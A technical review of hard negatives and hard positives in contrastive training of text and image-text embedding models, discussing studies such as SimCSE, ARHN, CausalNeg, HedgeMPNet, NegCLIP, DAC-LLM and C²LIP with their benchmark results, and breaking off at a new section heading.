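In *Macro* (2026), counterfactuals produced with Gemma3-12B improved accuracy on two classification datasets, while those from a simpler generation method lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. Finetuning on the original examples had already produced most of the improvement over the untrained model, which left little for the counterfactuals to add. The tests used each dataset's original test set, so they provide little evidence about generalisation. The training sets with counterfactuals were also larger than those without.

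Nobody seems to have repeated Huang and colleagues' comparison on a large current model, using equal amounts of edited and ordinary data and testing on new domains. Joshi and He's comparison of BERT and RoBERTa suggests that the edits would help such a model less, but DISCO's results suggest that today's models could write better edits than the crowd workers did.

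## Do hard negatives improve text embeddings?

An embedding is the vector that an encoder outputs for a whole text. Unlike a classifier, which only has to choose between a few known labels, an embedding has to work for searches and comparisons that nobody had in mind during training. Hard negatives are now a standard part of that training, and they tend to raise scores on the usual tests by a point or two, provided that most of them really are negative. Negation is a good way to test the separate question of whether they also teach an encoder the boundaries of a concept.

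### Contradictions as negatives

*SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) took its hard negatives from the natural language inference datasets SNLI and MNLI. For each premise, crowd workers had written an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory sentence. For "Two dogs are running in a park", these could be "There are animals outdoors", "The dogs are siblings" and "The dogs are asleep". The entailed sentence served as the premise's positive and the contradictory one as its hard negative.

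The loss is InfoNCE with all the contradictions in the batch as extra negatives. In a batch of 64 premises, each premise has one positive, one hard negative and 126 other negatives, nearly all of them easy.

Gao and colleagues trained BERT in several ways and measured how well its similarity estimates for sentence pairs agreed with human ratings. They reported this agreement as a rank correlation multiplied by 100.

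| Training data | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|
| unlabelled sentences, each paired with itself | 82.5 |
| premises with entailed sentences | 84.9 |
| the same, with contradictions as hard negatives | 86.2 |
| the same, with contradictions and neutral sentences as hard negatives | 85.3 |

In the first row, the encoder processes each sentence twice with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and the two slightly different vectors form a positive pair. Using entailed sentences as positives instead raised the score by 2.4 points, and adding contradictions as hard negatives raised it another 1.3. Halving or doubling the weight of the contradictions, or using more than one per premise, made almost no difference.

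Adding neutral sentences as negatives removed most of the gain, although they arguably come closest to following from the premise without doing so. People probably rate many of them as fairly similar to the premise, so an encoder that pushes them away does worse on this test. The test relies on graded human similarity ratings, which don't measure where any particular concept ends.

The comparison also doesn't control for the amount of data. Adding contradictions gave the encoder about 314,000 more sentences, and Gao and colleagues don't report a run that added the same number of unrelated sentences instead.

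### Negatives from a collection

Data for training search engines rarely comes with contradictions, so developers mine negatives with an existing search system, as in the second stage of Nomic Embed's training. *WebFAQ 2.0* (Dinzinger, Topi and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1.25 million questions in 20 languages. BM25, which scores passages by the words they share with the query, retrieved 200 candidates for each question. A slower, more accurate model then read each candidate together with the question and scored its relevance.

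Comparing mined negatives with an equal number of random ones can show whether their difficulty matters. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) finetuned the 0.6-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-0.6B with either 15 random passages or 15 passages found by BM25 as negatives for each query. They tested it on four search benchmarks with nDCG@10, which scores the ten highest-ranked passages and gives more credit for relevant ones near the top. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rose from 62.8 with random negatives to 64.7 with mined ones, and scores improved on every benchmark.

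The mined negatives improved the order of the results but made the model miss more relevant passages. Recall@10, the share of relevant passages that appear in the top ten, fell from 72.7 to 71.7 on average and declined on three of the four benchmarks. Dinzinger and colleagues likewise report that random negatives performed strongly in contrastive training on their data and that false negatives remained a problem.

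Dinzinger and colleagues got steadier improvements in languages other than English when they trained on the more accurate model's relevance scores instead of yes-or-no labels, though performance in English often dropped somewhat. With scores, a passage that partly answers a question can be rated in the middle, whereas a contrastive loss would treat it as wrong.

A mined negative can also stop being hard as the encoder improves. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Conan-Embedding-v2*, replace such negatives during training. If $S_0$ is a negative's similarity to the query at the start and $S$ is its current similarity, their rule replaces it when

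$$S_0<0.4\qquad\text{or}\qquad\big(1.2\,S<S_0\ \text{ and }\ S<0.7\big)$$

The method drops a negative that starts at a similarity of 0.78 once its similarity falls below 0.65, but drops one that starts at 0.90 only below 0.70, because the second limit then applies. Checking these similarities at every step adds almost no computation, since the loss already requires them. An earlier version checked only once every thousand steps.

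Conan-embedding-v2 has about 1.4 billion parameters and led the English and Chinese versions of MTEB, a broad benchmark for embeddings, in May 2025. Adding the replacement rule to the model's two other new training methods raised its English average from 72.1 to 73.5 and its Chinese average from 71.8 to 74.2. The training data already included negatives, so the comparison is presumably between refreshed and fixed negatives.

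### Answers that nobody labelled

Mining produces false negatives because no one can check every passage in a large collection against every query. *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (Huang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three documents answer a query but only one has a relevance label. A search system is likely to rank the other two highly, so they become hard negatives. InfoNCE then pushes them away from the query harder than it pushes the real near misses, as it did with the second refund request.

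One remedy that takes little compute is Nomic Embed's rule of accepting only candidates that score below 95% of the positive's similarity. The rule comes from NV-Retriever, a 2024 NVIDIA project, and developers still use it. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (Moreira, Ak and colleagues, 2026) applied it to encoders that search images of document pages. Huang and colleagues list simpler alternatives, such as skipping the first few results, rejecting everything above a fixed similarity, or requiring a fixed gap below the positive.

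All these rules filter passages by rank or similarity, so they can discard the negatives that would help an encoder most. The imaginary encoder for bank queries gave "Can I have a refund?" a similarity of 0.96 to the complaint about a missing refund, but only 0.86 to the request to reverse a purchase. If the purchase reversal were the positive, the limit would be about 0.82, so the rule would reject the complaint and keep the identity question. Yet the complaint is a true negative that the encoder has ranked too high. A more accurate scoring model makes this mistake less likely.

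Another remedy is to filter the candidates with a language model. Huang and colleagues use Llama 3.1 70B to grade each one as irrelevant, partially relevant or highly relevant, and keep only the irrelevant ones.

In *ARHN*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) also look for relevant passages that could serve as extra positives. They give the language model Qwen3-32B a query, its positive and up to ten mined negatives. Qwen first copies out the part of each passage that answers the query, or reports that there is none, then ranks the extracts by how well they answer it. A negative whose extract ranks above the positive's becomes a second positive. The method discards negatives that contain some answer but rank below the positive, and keeps those without an answer as negatives.

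For a query about when the United States adopted the Pledge of Allegiance, the labelled positive says that Congress formally adopted it in 1942, and a supposed negative says that Congress officially recognised it on June 22, 1942. Of ten negatives per query, Qwen relabelled an average of 1.6 as positives and removed another 2.2 as doubtful, or 38% in total.

Choi and colleagues tested the method by training E5-base, an encoder with about 110 million parameters, on roughly 680,000 query–passage pairs from seven datasets. The table gives average nDCG@10 on seven test sets from domains not in the training data and on nine others. RLHN is an earlier method that uses GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to relabel negatives.

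| Treatment of the mined negatives | Seven new domains | Nine other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| none | 42.5 | 57.3 |
| 95% rule | 43.1 | 57.2 |
| RLHN | 44.5 | 57.0 |
| ARHN, removal only | 42.7 | 57.4 |
| ARHN, relabelling only | 43.2 | 57.2 |
| ARHN, both | 44.6 | 57.9 |

ARHN gained 2.1 points on new domains but only 0.6 on the other nine test sets. Three of those nine (DBPedia, Climate-FEVER and SciFact) are also missing from the list of training datasets. On the five that are clearly on the list, the average score rose from 67.0 to 67.7. With a larger encoder built on Mistral-7B, the gains were 1.1 points on new domains and again about 0.6 on the other nine.

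The gain on new domains is evidence of robustness, meaning accuracy on unfamiliar data. But it doesn't show the effect of cleaner negatives alone, because ARHN also adds positives. Removing doubtful negatives without adding positives gained only 0.2 points on those domains.

ARHN also depends on how accurate the labelling model is. Qwen3-8B changed or removed seven of every ten negatives, and training on the resulting data lowered the average score over all 16 test sets from 50.8 to 50.1. Even Qwen3-32B agreed only moderately with two human judges on which negatives were false (Cohen's kappa of 0.37, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

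### Negatives written by a language model

A language model can also write the negatives, which removes the need to search a collection for near misses it may not contain. Zhang and colleagues show that this can do more harm than good. They asked a language model to write three hard negatives for each query and its positive, without detailed guidance. These looked harder than mined negatives because they were closer to the query on average, with a cosine similarity of 0.63 against 0.53.

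The written negatives also had a recognisable style. When Zhang and colleagues clustered the vectors of queries, positives and both kinds of negative for 2,000 queries, about 24% of the written negatives fell into clusters that contained nothing else. No such clusters formed for the other kinds of text. The affected queries differed across three rounds of writing, which suggests that the cause was the writing process rather than particular topics.

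The isolated negatives were more often vague background text or off topic. Those that mixed with ordinary passages tended to have a specific fact wrong, such as the person or the year.

Every positive is an ordinary passage from the collection, so an encoder can lower its loss on the written negatives by using this style to detect model-written text, regardless of the query. This is useless in an actual search, where all the candidates are ordinary passages. The table shows nDCG@10 on the four benchmarks. "Guided" negatives come from a more careful writing procedure.

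| Negatives used in training | mMARCO (Chinese) | HotpotQA | NQ | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 66.48 | 54.49 | 76.70 | 53.56 | 62.81 |
| mined | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 | 64.65 |
| written without guidance | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.71 |
| guided | 34.58 | 11.17 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 11.45 |
| mined and written without guidance | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 | 63.05 |
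| mined and guided, with an added loss term (CausalNeg) | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 | 66.55 |

Training on written negatives alone left the model almost unable to search. Adding three written negatives to 15 mined ones improved results slightly on one benchmark and worsened them on the other three. On NQ and TriviaQA, the mixture did worse than random negatives.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the harm to gradient drift. Early in training, the gradients from the written negatives point roughly opposite to those from the positives, as expected if both depend on the same features of relevance. Later, the two are closer to perpendicular. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the written negatives have begun to train the model to detect a text's source instead of its relevance.

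| Stage of training | Softmax weight, written ÷ mined | Cosine with the positive's gradient | Gradient size, written ÷ mined |
|---|---|---|---|
| early | 1.10 | −0.73 | 0.91 |
| middle | 0.25 | −0.53 | 1.22 |
| late | 0.0046 | −0.24 | 1.42 |

The last column is central to the paper's argument because it appears to show that the written negatives still change the model strongly after it has learned to reject them. But its values are hard to reconcile with the InfoNCE gradient. A negative's effect on the parameters is its softmax weight multiplied by how strongly its similarity responds to changes in those parameters. With a weight ratio of 0.0046, the similarities of written negatives would have to respond about 300 times as strongly to produce an effect ratio of 1.42.

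If the reported sizes leave out the softmax weight, the written negatives have almost no effect late in training, so the damage must happen earlier. In a second comparison in the same paper, the ratio is also 0.58 late in training for the same kind of mixture. The lower search scores are solid evidence of harm, but it is less certain that gradient drift explains it.

The remedy, CausalNeg, changes both how negatives are written and how the embedding model is trained. A language model first lists the requirements that make the positive a good answer, then writes a passage that violates exactly one of them. The passage might describe a related enzyme instead of the right one, the enzyme's structure when the query is about its function, or events of 2017 when the query is about 2019. Like Winston's near misses, each passage differs from a positive in one relevant respect. The language model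 also imitates passages from the collection, which reduced the share of written negatives in clusters of their own from 24% to 3%.

The second change adds a term to the loss. For each query, a softmax over the similarities of all its negatives gives each one a probability $p_i$. Let $\tilde p_i$ be the written negatives' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. The added term is

$$\lambda\left[\sum_{i\in\text{written}}\tilde p_i\log\tilde p_i+\Big(\sum_{i\in\text{written}}p_i-\frac{n_{\text{written}}}{n_{\text{all}}}\Big)^2\right]$$

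The squared part keeps the written negatives' total probability near their share of the examples, which is one sixth for 3 written and 15 mined, so they can't all become trivially easy. The first part, a negative entropy, pushes the written negatives toward equal similarity to the query, because entropy is highest when their probabilities are equal. Zhang and colleagues intend it to do the reverse and spread them over a range of similarities. The term can still discourage the shortcut by keeping the written negatives' weight close to that of mined negatives.

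CausalNeg scored 1.90 points higher on average than mined negatives alone and 3.50 points higher than the unguided mixture. On TriviaQA, mined negatives alone scored 56.75. Guided writing without the added term raised the score to 57.61, and the added term with unguided writing raised it to 57.11. Both changes together reached 59.02, and using ten written negatives per query instead of three raised that to 60.65.

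CausalNeg was trained on 18 negatives per query and the mined baseline on 15, so some of the gain could come from having more negatives. The training and test queries came from the same four datasets, so the results don't show whether single-requirement negatives help in a new domain.

### Negation as a test of the boundary

Adding "not" to a sentence changes few words but reverses its meaning, so an encoder that mostly tracks vocabulary will fail to separate the two versions. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which the encoder MPNet gives "Global warming is real." a higher similarity to "Global warming is a hoax." (0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real." (0.78).

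Truong and colleagues built triples to correct this. They took 50,000 sentences from five common datasets, including SNLI and a set of image captions, and asked GPT-3.5 to negate each one in four ways:

- with the verb, as in "is not flying"
- with an absolute word such as "no" or "never"
- with a prefix or suffix such as "un-" or "-less"
- with a word of opposite meaning, such as "grounded" for a plane that was flying

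GPT-3.5 also wrote two hedged versions of each sentence, one with a single word such as "reportedly" and one with a phrase such as "not entirely clear". Each prompt included a cue drawn at random from a list, because the model otherwise kept repeating the same few cues. After Truong and colleagues removed outputs that differed too much from the original, 31,000 sentences remained. Each triple contained an original sentence, one of its two hedged versions as the positive, and one of its four negated versions as the hard negative, for a total of 248,000 triples.

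A hedged sentence is a questionable positive, because "I will probably go to school" claims less than "I will go to school". Truong and colleagues assume only that the hedged sentence is closer in meaning to the original than the negated one is. Even that assumption could fail for some of their cues, such as "unlikely" and "impossible".

The design does avoid two shortcuts. GPT-3.5 wrote both the positives and the negatives, so a model can't use GPT-3.5's style to tell them apart. Many of the hedging phrases also contain "not", so that word alone doesn't mark a negative.

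They finetuned MPNet on the triples with a contrastive loss to produce HedgeMPNet. The main test was NevIR, which has pairs of documents that differ in a negation and one query for each document. The model must rank both documents correctly for both queries, and random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. ExcluIR uses queries that exclude something, such as a request for all of an actor's films except one, and random guessing succeeds 50% of the time. Jina and NegMPNet are earlier encoders whose training data included simpler negations.

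| Encoder | NevIR | ExcluIR | MTEB retrieval | MTEB classification | MTEB average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 8.10 | 69.29 | 43.10 | 65.07 | 58.79 |
| Jina | 14.61 | 57.36 | 44.81 | 67.76 | 57.38 |
| NegMPNet | 18.08 | 46.76 | 36.12 | 70.83 | 56.82 |
| HedgeMPNet | 40.56 | 73.09 | 35.75 | 69.74 | 57.14 |

MPNet did much worse than chance on NevIR. An encoder that ignores negation tends to prefer the same document for both queries, so it gets one query wrong and fails the pair. HedgeMPNet succeeded on about 41% of pairs, five times as often as MPNet. Two other tests compare an encoder's similarity scores for pairs of negated or otherwise altered sentences with the scores assigned to those pairs. HedgeMPNet's rank correlations on these tests were 55.7 and 47.3, compared with 34.9 and 16.2 for MPNet.

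The MTEB average fell by only 1.65 points, which Truong and colleagues describe as comparable performance. But scores fell by more than 7 points on ordinary retrieval and almost 7 on clustering, and a gain of nearly 5 on classification partly offset these losses in the average. HedgeMPNet would be a poor replacement for MPNet in a search engine unless many queries involved negation.

Another experiment separates the effects of the positives and negatives. It uses fewer general tests, so the scores in the last two columns differ from those above.

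| Finetuning of MPNet | NevIR | Average of four negation tests | Retrieval | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8.10 | 32.13 | 48.46 | 60.73 |
| original positives, varied negations | 35.72 | 55.57 | 30.88 | 56.33 |
| hedged positives, original negations | 9.83 | 29.98 | 48.79 | 61.00 |
| hedged positives, varied negations | 40.56 | 54.17 | 34.61 | 57.27 |

The last two rows both use hedged positives but differ in their negations. The original negations, which mostly add "not" to the verb, barely changed the NevIR score, while the four kinds of negation raised it by about 30 points. This agrees with Joshi and He's finding that classifiers trained on narrow edits learn little beyond those edits. The training sets may also have differed in size, so the variety of negations might not explain the whole difference.

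The varied negations also lowered the model's retrieval score. Truong and colleagues attribute such drops to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities. The model trained with the original negations kept its retrieval score, so finetuning on short sentences can't fully explain the drop. Judging by this experiment, the same training that taught the encoder to separate negated sentences also disturbed the similarities that ordinary search relies on.

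Truong and colleagues also finetuned a generative model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to answer whether pairs of sentences from the triples had opposite meanings. Llama can read a query and both documents together, and its NevIR score rose from 74.0 to 78.1 with finetuning. Its average over the four negation tests rose from 66.9 to 77.2, but its accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 75.4% to 67.1%. Because Llama was trained on a yes-or-no question, this result provides little evidence about contrastive losses. Llama-3 dates from 2024 and the untreated encoders in the earlier comparison from 2023 or before, so newer models may start from higher scores.

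### Retrieval scores and concept representations

MPNet was much better than HedgeMPNet at ordinary retrieval and much worse at negation. An encoder scores well on search benchmarks by ranking a relevant passage above the rest of a collection, most of which concerns other subjects. It can do this by representing the topic accurately, even if it gives a statement and its denial almost the same embedding. The gains from mined negatives, refreshed negatives and ARHN are therefore evidence of better ranking, but not of more accurate concept boundaries.

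NevIR gives more direct evidence about a boundary because the documents in each pair share their topic and most of their words. However, it has no paraphrases, so it can't detect whether an encoder reacts too strongly to every small edit. In HedgeMPNet, the similarity score for "There is no doubt that global warming is real" rose from 0.78 to 0.85, while the score for the hoax sentence fell to 0.39. This suggests that the encoder had learned to do more than reject negative words, but it is a single example that Truong and colleagues chose as an illustration.

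The classification tests in MTEB come closest to measuring a concept representation because they work much like linear probes. HedgeMPNet's improvement over MPNet was especially large on sentiment, which people often express through hedges and negative words. Sentiment thus became easier to read from the vectors even as retrieval got worse, though similarity searches may not use the sentiment information.

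Li and colleagues note that a leading encoder may give a low score to a text with five fairy tales when the query is "3 fairy tales", and they count this as an error because the subject is the same. A parent looking for any bedtime stories would agree, but a teacher who needs exactly three might want the low score. An encoder that gives the query and the text one fixed similarity can't satisfy both, because the text is a positive for the parent and a hard negative for the teacher.

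## Why do models trained on hard negatives reject correct paraphrases?

Models that match pictures to captions allow a more direct test of hard negatives against hard positives than search engines do, because a photograph can be used to check whether "chestnut grass" describes the same scene as "brown grass", which a search query leaves open. Their text encoders are similar to the ones used for search, so the results are also relevant to how language models represent concepts.

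The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors in the same space, and OpenAI trained it with InfoNCE on images and their captions. The cosine similarity between an image's vector and a caption's vector measures how well the caption fits the image.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) showed in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* that CLIP often fails to distinguish "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". Given a picture and two such captions, it chose correctly 61% of the time for verbs and 56% for spatial relations, where chance is 50%. They also shuffled the words in the captions of two standard image-retrieval datasets, and most models found the right pictures almost as well as before. A random batch rarely contains two captions with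 the same words in a different order, so the contrastive loss does little to train CLIP to represent word order.

NegCLIP is a version of CLIP finetuned with hard negatives to make it more sensitive to word order. Each training batch included captions with swapped words and images that closely resembled one another. NegCLIP did much better than CLIP on tests of word order, and other groups soon produced variants trained with different caption edits. These tests measured only whether a model rejected wrong captions, not whether it accepted correct ones that had been reworded.

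### Adding a correct paraphrase to the test

Kamath and colleagues took 56,191 images whose captions already had a hard negative in an earlier benchmark, and gave each one a hard positive, an altered caption that keeps the original meaning. In 27,443 cases, the edit replaces a word or phrase. For "cutting board next to pan", the negative uses "far from" and the positive uses "near". In the other 28,748 cases, the edit swaps two words or phrases. For "the crouched cat and the open door", the negative is "the open cat and the crouched door" and the positive is "the open door and the crouched cat".

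Write $s(c)$, $s(n)$ and $s(p)$ for the scores a model gives to the original caption, the hard negative and the hard positive. The older benchmarks required only $s(c)>s(n)$. Kamath and colleagues use two further measures:

$$\text{augmented accuracy:}\quad s(c)>s(n)\ \text{ and }\ s(p)>s(n)$$

$$\text{brittleness:}\quad s(c)>s(n)>s(p)\ \text{ or }\ s(p)>s(n)>s(c)$$

An answer is brittle when the model ranks the wrong caption between the two correct ones, which Kamath and colleagues treat as a sign of oversensitivity. A model that ranked the three captions at random would score 33.3% on each measure. In the remaining third of cases, it would rank the wrong caption above both correct ones. Subtracting the two scores from 100% gives this share for real models too.

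The table shows results for replacements, except for the last column, which shows brittleness on swaps. All the models were finetuned from the same CLIP model. CREPE-Replace and SVLC were trained with negatives made by replacing words or phrases. DAC-LLM and DAC-SAM were trained with the same kind of negatives as SVLC, plus several machine-written captions per image.

| Model | Original beats negative | Both correct captions beat negative | Brittleness | Negative beats both | Brittleness on swaps |
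|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 | 30.0 | 21.7 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 21.5 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| CREPE-Replace | 73.7 | 53.9 | 23.9 | 22.2 | 25.4 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 44.5 | 39.9 | 15.6 | 20.8 |
| DAC-SAM | 86.9 | 55.9 | 32.5 | 11.6 | 25.6 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 | 11.0 | 21.6 |

DAC-LLM chose the original caption over the negative 87.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for CLIP. Its accuracy fell to 48.9% when the paraphrase also had to rank above the negative. In 38.7% of cases, it ranked the original caption above the false one but ranked a correct paraphrase below it. On samples of 100 replacements and 100 swaps, people scored 97% and 100% respectively and never made this error.

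DAC-LLM's 48.9% is still slightly better than CLIP's 46.8%. CLIP ranked the negative above both correct captions in 30% of cases, compared with only 11% for DAC-LLM, but an increase in brittle errors offset most of that reduction. Kamath and colleagues tested seven finetuned models on both types of edit, and augmented accuracy was higher than CLIP's in 11 of the 14 comparisons. Training on hard negatives usually helped, but by far less than the older benchmarks suggested.

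Brittleness fell in four of the 14 comparisons, including NegCLIP's on replacements, although Kamath and colleagues say that it rose in almost all cases. The increases on swaps were small, at most 4.7 points. The large increases came from SVLC and the two DAC models on replacements, the kind of edit they had trained on. One reason for caution about their size is that all the replacement positives come from a fixed list of substitutes for 14 relations and 24 attributes, so a model that misjudges one common substitute gets many items wrong.

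### When every edit changes the label

If a model is trained only on original captions and hard negatives, every altered caption it is trained on is wrong. It can therefore fit the training data by learning to recognise altered captions and lower their scores, without determining whether the alteration changed the meaning. This shortcut fails only when an altered caption is still correct, as in a correct paraphrase, and the training data contain no such captions.

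The average scores on replacements fit this explanation.

| Model | Original caption | Hard negative | Hard positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.234 | 0.226 | 0.229 |
| DAC-LLM | 0.160 | 0.134 | 0.131 |
| trained on both kinds of edit | 0.232 | 0.220 | 0.231 |

CLIP's score barely changes with either edit. DAC-LLM lowers the score by an average of 0.026 for a hard negative and 0.029 for a hard positive, so it penalises the paraphrase slightly more than the false caption. It also gives the original caption a much lower score than CLIP does. Correct captions scored by DAC-LLM could therefore fall below the fixed CLIP score that some developers use to filter training data or grade generated pictures.

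This problem has more in common with the search model that learned to recognise the style of machine-written negatives than with the incomplete edits that made some text classifiers neglect useful features. Many of the altered captions here are also easy to recognise without the picture because they describe unlikely things, such as an open cat or a crouched door. An encoder that penalises odd phrasing would reject these captions for the wrong reason, and might also reject a correct but unusual paraphrase such as "chestnut grass". Swaps such as "the open door and the crouched cat" read normally, which may be why brittleness rose less on them.

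If models learn to detect edits in general, oversensitivity should carry over from one type of edit to the other. Kamath and colleagues report a small carryover, but only from replacements to swaps. Models trained on replacements averaged 23.2 on brittleness to swaps, compared with 21.7 for CLIP. Those trained on swaps averaged 20.7 on brittleness to replacements, below CLIP's 23.2. Edit detection explains DAC-LLM's behaviour well, but the shortcut seems fairly specific to the type of edit.

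Training on extra correct captions doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. SVLC+Pos adds paraphrases to SVLC's training, and the two DAC models add new descriptions of the image, yet all three were more brittle than CLIP on replacements. Kamath and colleagues suggest that these captions differ too much from the original to show which small edits are harmless. They also conclude that the paraphrases made SVLC more oversensitive, but brittleness rose only on swaps, from 20.8 to 22.8, and fell on replacements, from 39.9 to 29.8. The paraphrases did clearly reduce accuracy on swaps, from 61.6% to 45.4% with the hard positive included.

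### Training on both kinds of edit

The obvious fix is to also train on small edits that leave the label unchanged. Kamath and colleagues used Llama 2 to rewrite 591,753 COCO captions by replacing words or swapping phrases without changing the meaning. They also generated one hard negative for each caption, which made 1,775,259 training examples including the original captions. They then finetuned CLIP on different subsets of these examples.

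| Edits used in finetuning | Replacements, augmented accuracy | Replacements, brittleness | Swaps, augmented accuracy | Swaps, brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (CLIP) | 46.8 | 23.2 | 49.6 | 21.7 |
| hard negatives | 55.7 | 21.0 | 60.5 | 25.1 |
| hard positives | 49.8 | 15.8 | 51.2 | 25.0 |
| both | 58.0 | 16.9 | 61.1 | 22.9 |
| both, swaps only | 51.6 | 18.6 | 61.9 | 21.2 |
| both, replacements only | 59.0 | 17.8 | 55.6 | 26.5 |

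Adding hard positives to hard negatives raised augmented accuracy on replacements from 55.7% to 58.0% and lowered brittleness from 21.0 to 16.9. The changes on swaps were smaller. But accuracy on replacements in the older test fell from 73.9% to 69.0%. The model trained on both kinds was also trained on 50% more examples than the one trained on hard negatives alone, so some of the benefit could come from the extra text.

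A model trained only on hard positives learned the opposite shortcut, that edits never matter. It had the lowest brittleness on replacements, but only because it ranked the negative above both correct captions in 34% of cases. On the older test, it scored 58.5% on replacements, below CLIP's 61.6%, though it did better than CLIP on swaps. Low brittleness is therefore a good sign only when accuracy is also high.

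Kamath and colleagues found that the repair did not carry over from one type of edit to the other. The clearest evidence is that the model trained only on replacements was more brittle on swaps than CLIP. The evidence in the other direction is mixed. Training only on swaps gave lower accuracy on replacements than training on both types, but brittleness still fell to 18.6, compared with CLIP's 23.2. Teaching a model about synonyms may therefore not teach it which changes of word order are harmless.

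### Looser paraphrases and a test without pictures

Later studies have mostly used a different test of correct rewordings. Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, extended SugarCrepe, a benchmark that pairs each correct caption with one hard negative. They asked the language model Mistral 7B for a second correct caption with different wording, and two experts corrected the results. One item has these three captions:

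- "A tractor and two boats beside the water" (correct)
- "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water" (correct)
- "A tractor and two boats far from the water" (wrong)

Each of the 4,757 items in SugarCrepe++ has two correct captions and one wrong one. The wrong caption shares more words with the first correct caption than the second correct caption does, so a model that judges by vocabulary will tend to group the first correct caption with the wrong one. A model passes an item only if it scores both correct captions above the wrong one.

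Dumpala and colleagues also removed the picture and compared the captions with each other. To pass this text-only test, the encoder must rate the two correct captions as more similar to each other than either is to the wrong one. They concluded that the text encoders were the main bottleneck in image-text models. Encoders trained only on text also tended to rate captions as more similar when they shared more words.

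These rewordings change much more than one word or phrase, so they are not hard positives in the narrow sense. Failing the test can show that an encoder relies too heavily on vocabulary, but not that it rejects small edits that preserve meaning.

### Training on phrases instead of hard negatives

In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) question the use of hard negatives, arguing that models trained on them learn the rules that produced the edits and lose general ability. They attribute the failure to link words such as "red" and "couch" to two features of ordinary training. Captions are often so long that the words alone, in any order, identify the picture. The encoders also compress everything into a single vector, and the link between the words may already be lost by then.

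Their method, C²LIP, finetunes SigLIP, a successor to CLIP that treats every image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question. Parsing software first extracts noun phrases such as "a red couch" from each caption. For an image vector $v_i$ and a phrase vector $c_j$, the main added loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\frac1K\sum_{i,j}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}(\tau\,v_i\cdot c_j+b)\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of phrases in the batch and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The label $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the phrase comes from that image's caption and −1 if it doesn't. Unlike in the earlier formulas, $\tau$ multiplies the similarity, and both $\tau$ and $b$ are learned numbers. A second loss uses the phrase to pick out the relevant parts of the image before comparing them.

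The title is accurate in that nobody has to write hard negatives, but the loss still contains negatives, and shorter phrases probably make them harder. A long caption about a red couch in a sunlit room differs from every other caption in many ways, while the phrase "a red couch" differs from another picture's "a green couch" only in color. When both phrases occur in a batch, "a green couch" acts as a hard negative for the first picture, and it reads as naturally as the positive. Some of these phrases may also be false negatives, because another picture's "a wooden table" could describe the first picture too.

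The table gives results from Pham and colleagues. The two SugarCrepe++ columns show averages over the benchmark's five subsets. The last column shows zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, where the model classifies each photograph by matching it to a class name, without further training.

| Model | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++, with pictures | SugarCrepe++, text only | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1 | 60.0 | 47.3 | 63.3 |
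| NegCLIP | 82.5 | 62.8 | 58.1 | 55.7 |
| DAC-LLM | 86.4 | 45.1 | 43.0 | 51.1 |
| CLIC | 83.1 | 69.6 | 45.7 | 66.6 |
| SigLIP | 79.5 | 63.5 | 51.5 | 76.1 |
| SigLIP, ordinary finetuning | 81.7 | 64.0 | 55.4 | 75.9 |
| C²LIP | 85.6 | 69.9 | 62.9 | 73.5 |

DAC-LLM has the best SugarCrepe score in the table but falls below CLIP on both versions of SugarCrepe++. This agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found on a separate set of captions. C²LIP is nearly as good as DAC-LLM on SugarCrepe and the best on SugarCrepe++, where it averages 66.4 over both versions, compared with 44.0 for DAC-LLM.

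C²LIP also started from a stronger model, so the phrases account for only part of its lead over the CLIP-based methods. A fairer baseline is SigLIP finetuned in the ordinary way on the same captions, which C²LIP beats by an average of 6.7 points on SugarCrepe++. NegCLIP beats CLIP by 6.9 points, although part of that gain could come from finetuning on COCO captions rather than from its hard negatives. NegCLIP improved much more on the text-only version of the benchmark than on the version with pictures.

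CLIC, described in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025), also counts against the claim that hard negatives don't generalise. It joins two pictures and their captions, then makes a hard negative by swapping a word from one caption with a word of the same type from the other. It also uses several differently worded positives for each joined picture. On SugarCrepe++ with pictures, CLIC does almost as well as C²LIP, despite starting from a weaker model. On the text-only version it is no better than CLIP, so its text encoder may still place correct rewordings too far apart, even though CLIC now matches them to the right pictures.

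C²LIP keeps more of its original ability than most of its rivals, but it does lose some zero-shot ability, contrary to the paper's full title. Its average accuracy over 11 classification sets fell from 79.0% to 76.7%, and its accuracy at identifying types of aircraft fell from 43.8% to 32.8%. Pham and colleagues attribute the decline on ImageNet partly to the narrower finetuning data. That can't be the main reason, because ordinary finetuning on the same data left ImageNet accuracy at 75.9% and aircraft accuracy at 44.4%. Their other explanation, that the phrase losses make the model describe the whole scene instead of its main object, fits these results better.

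### Choosing which word to change

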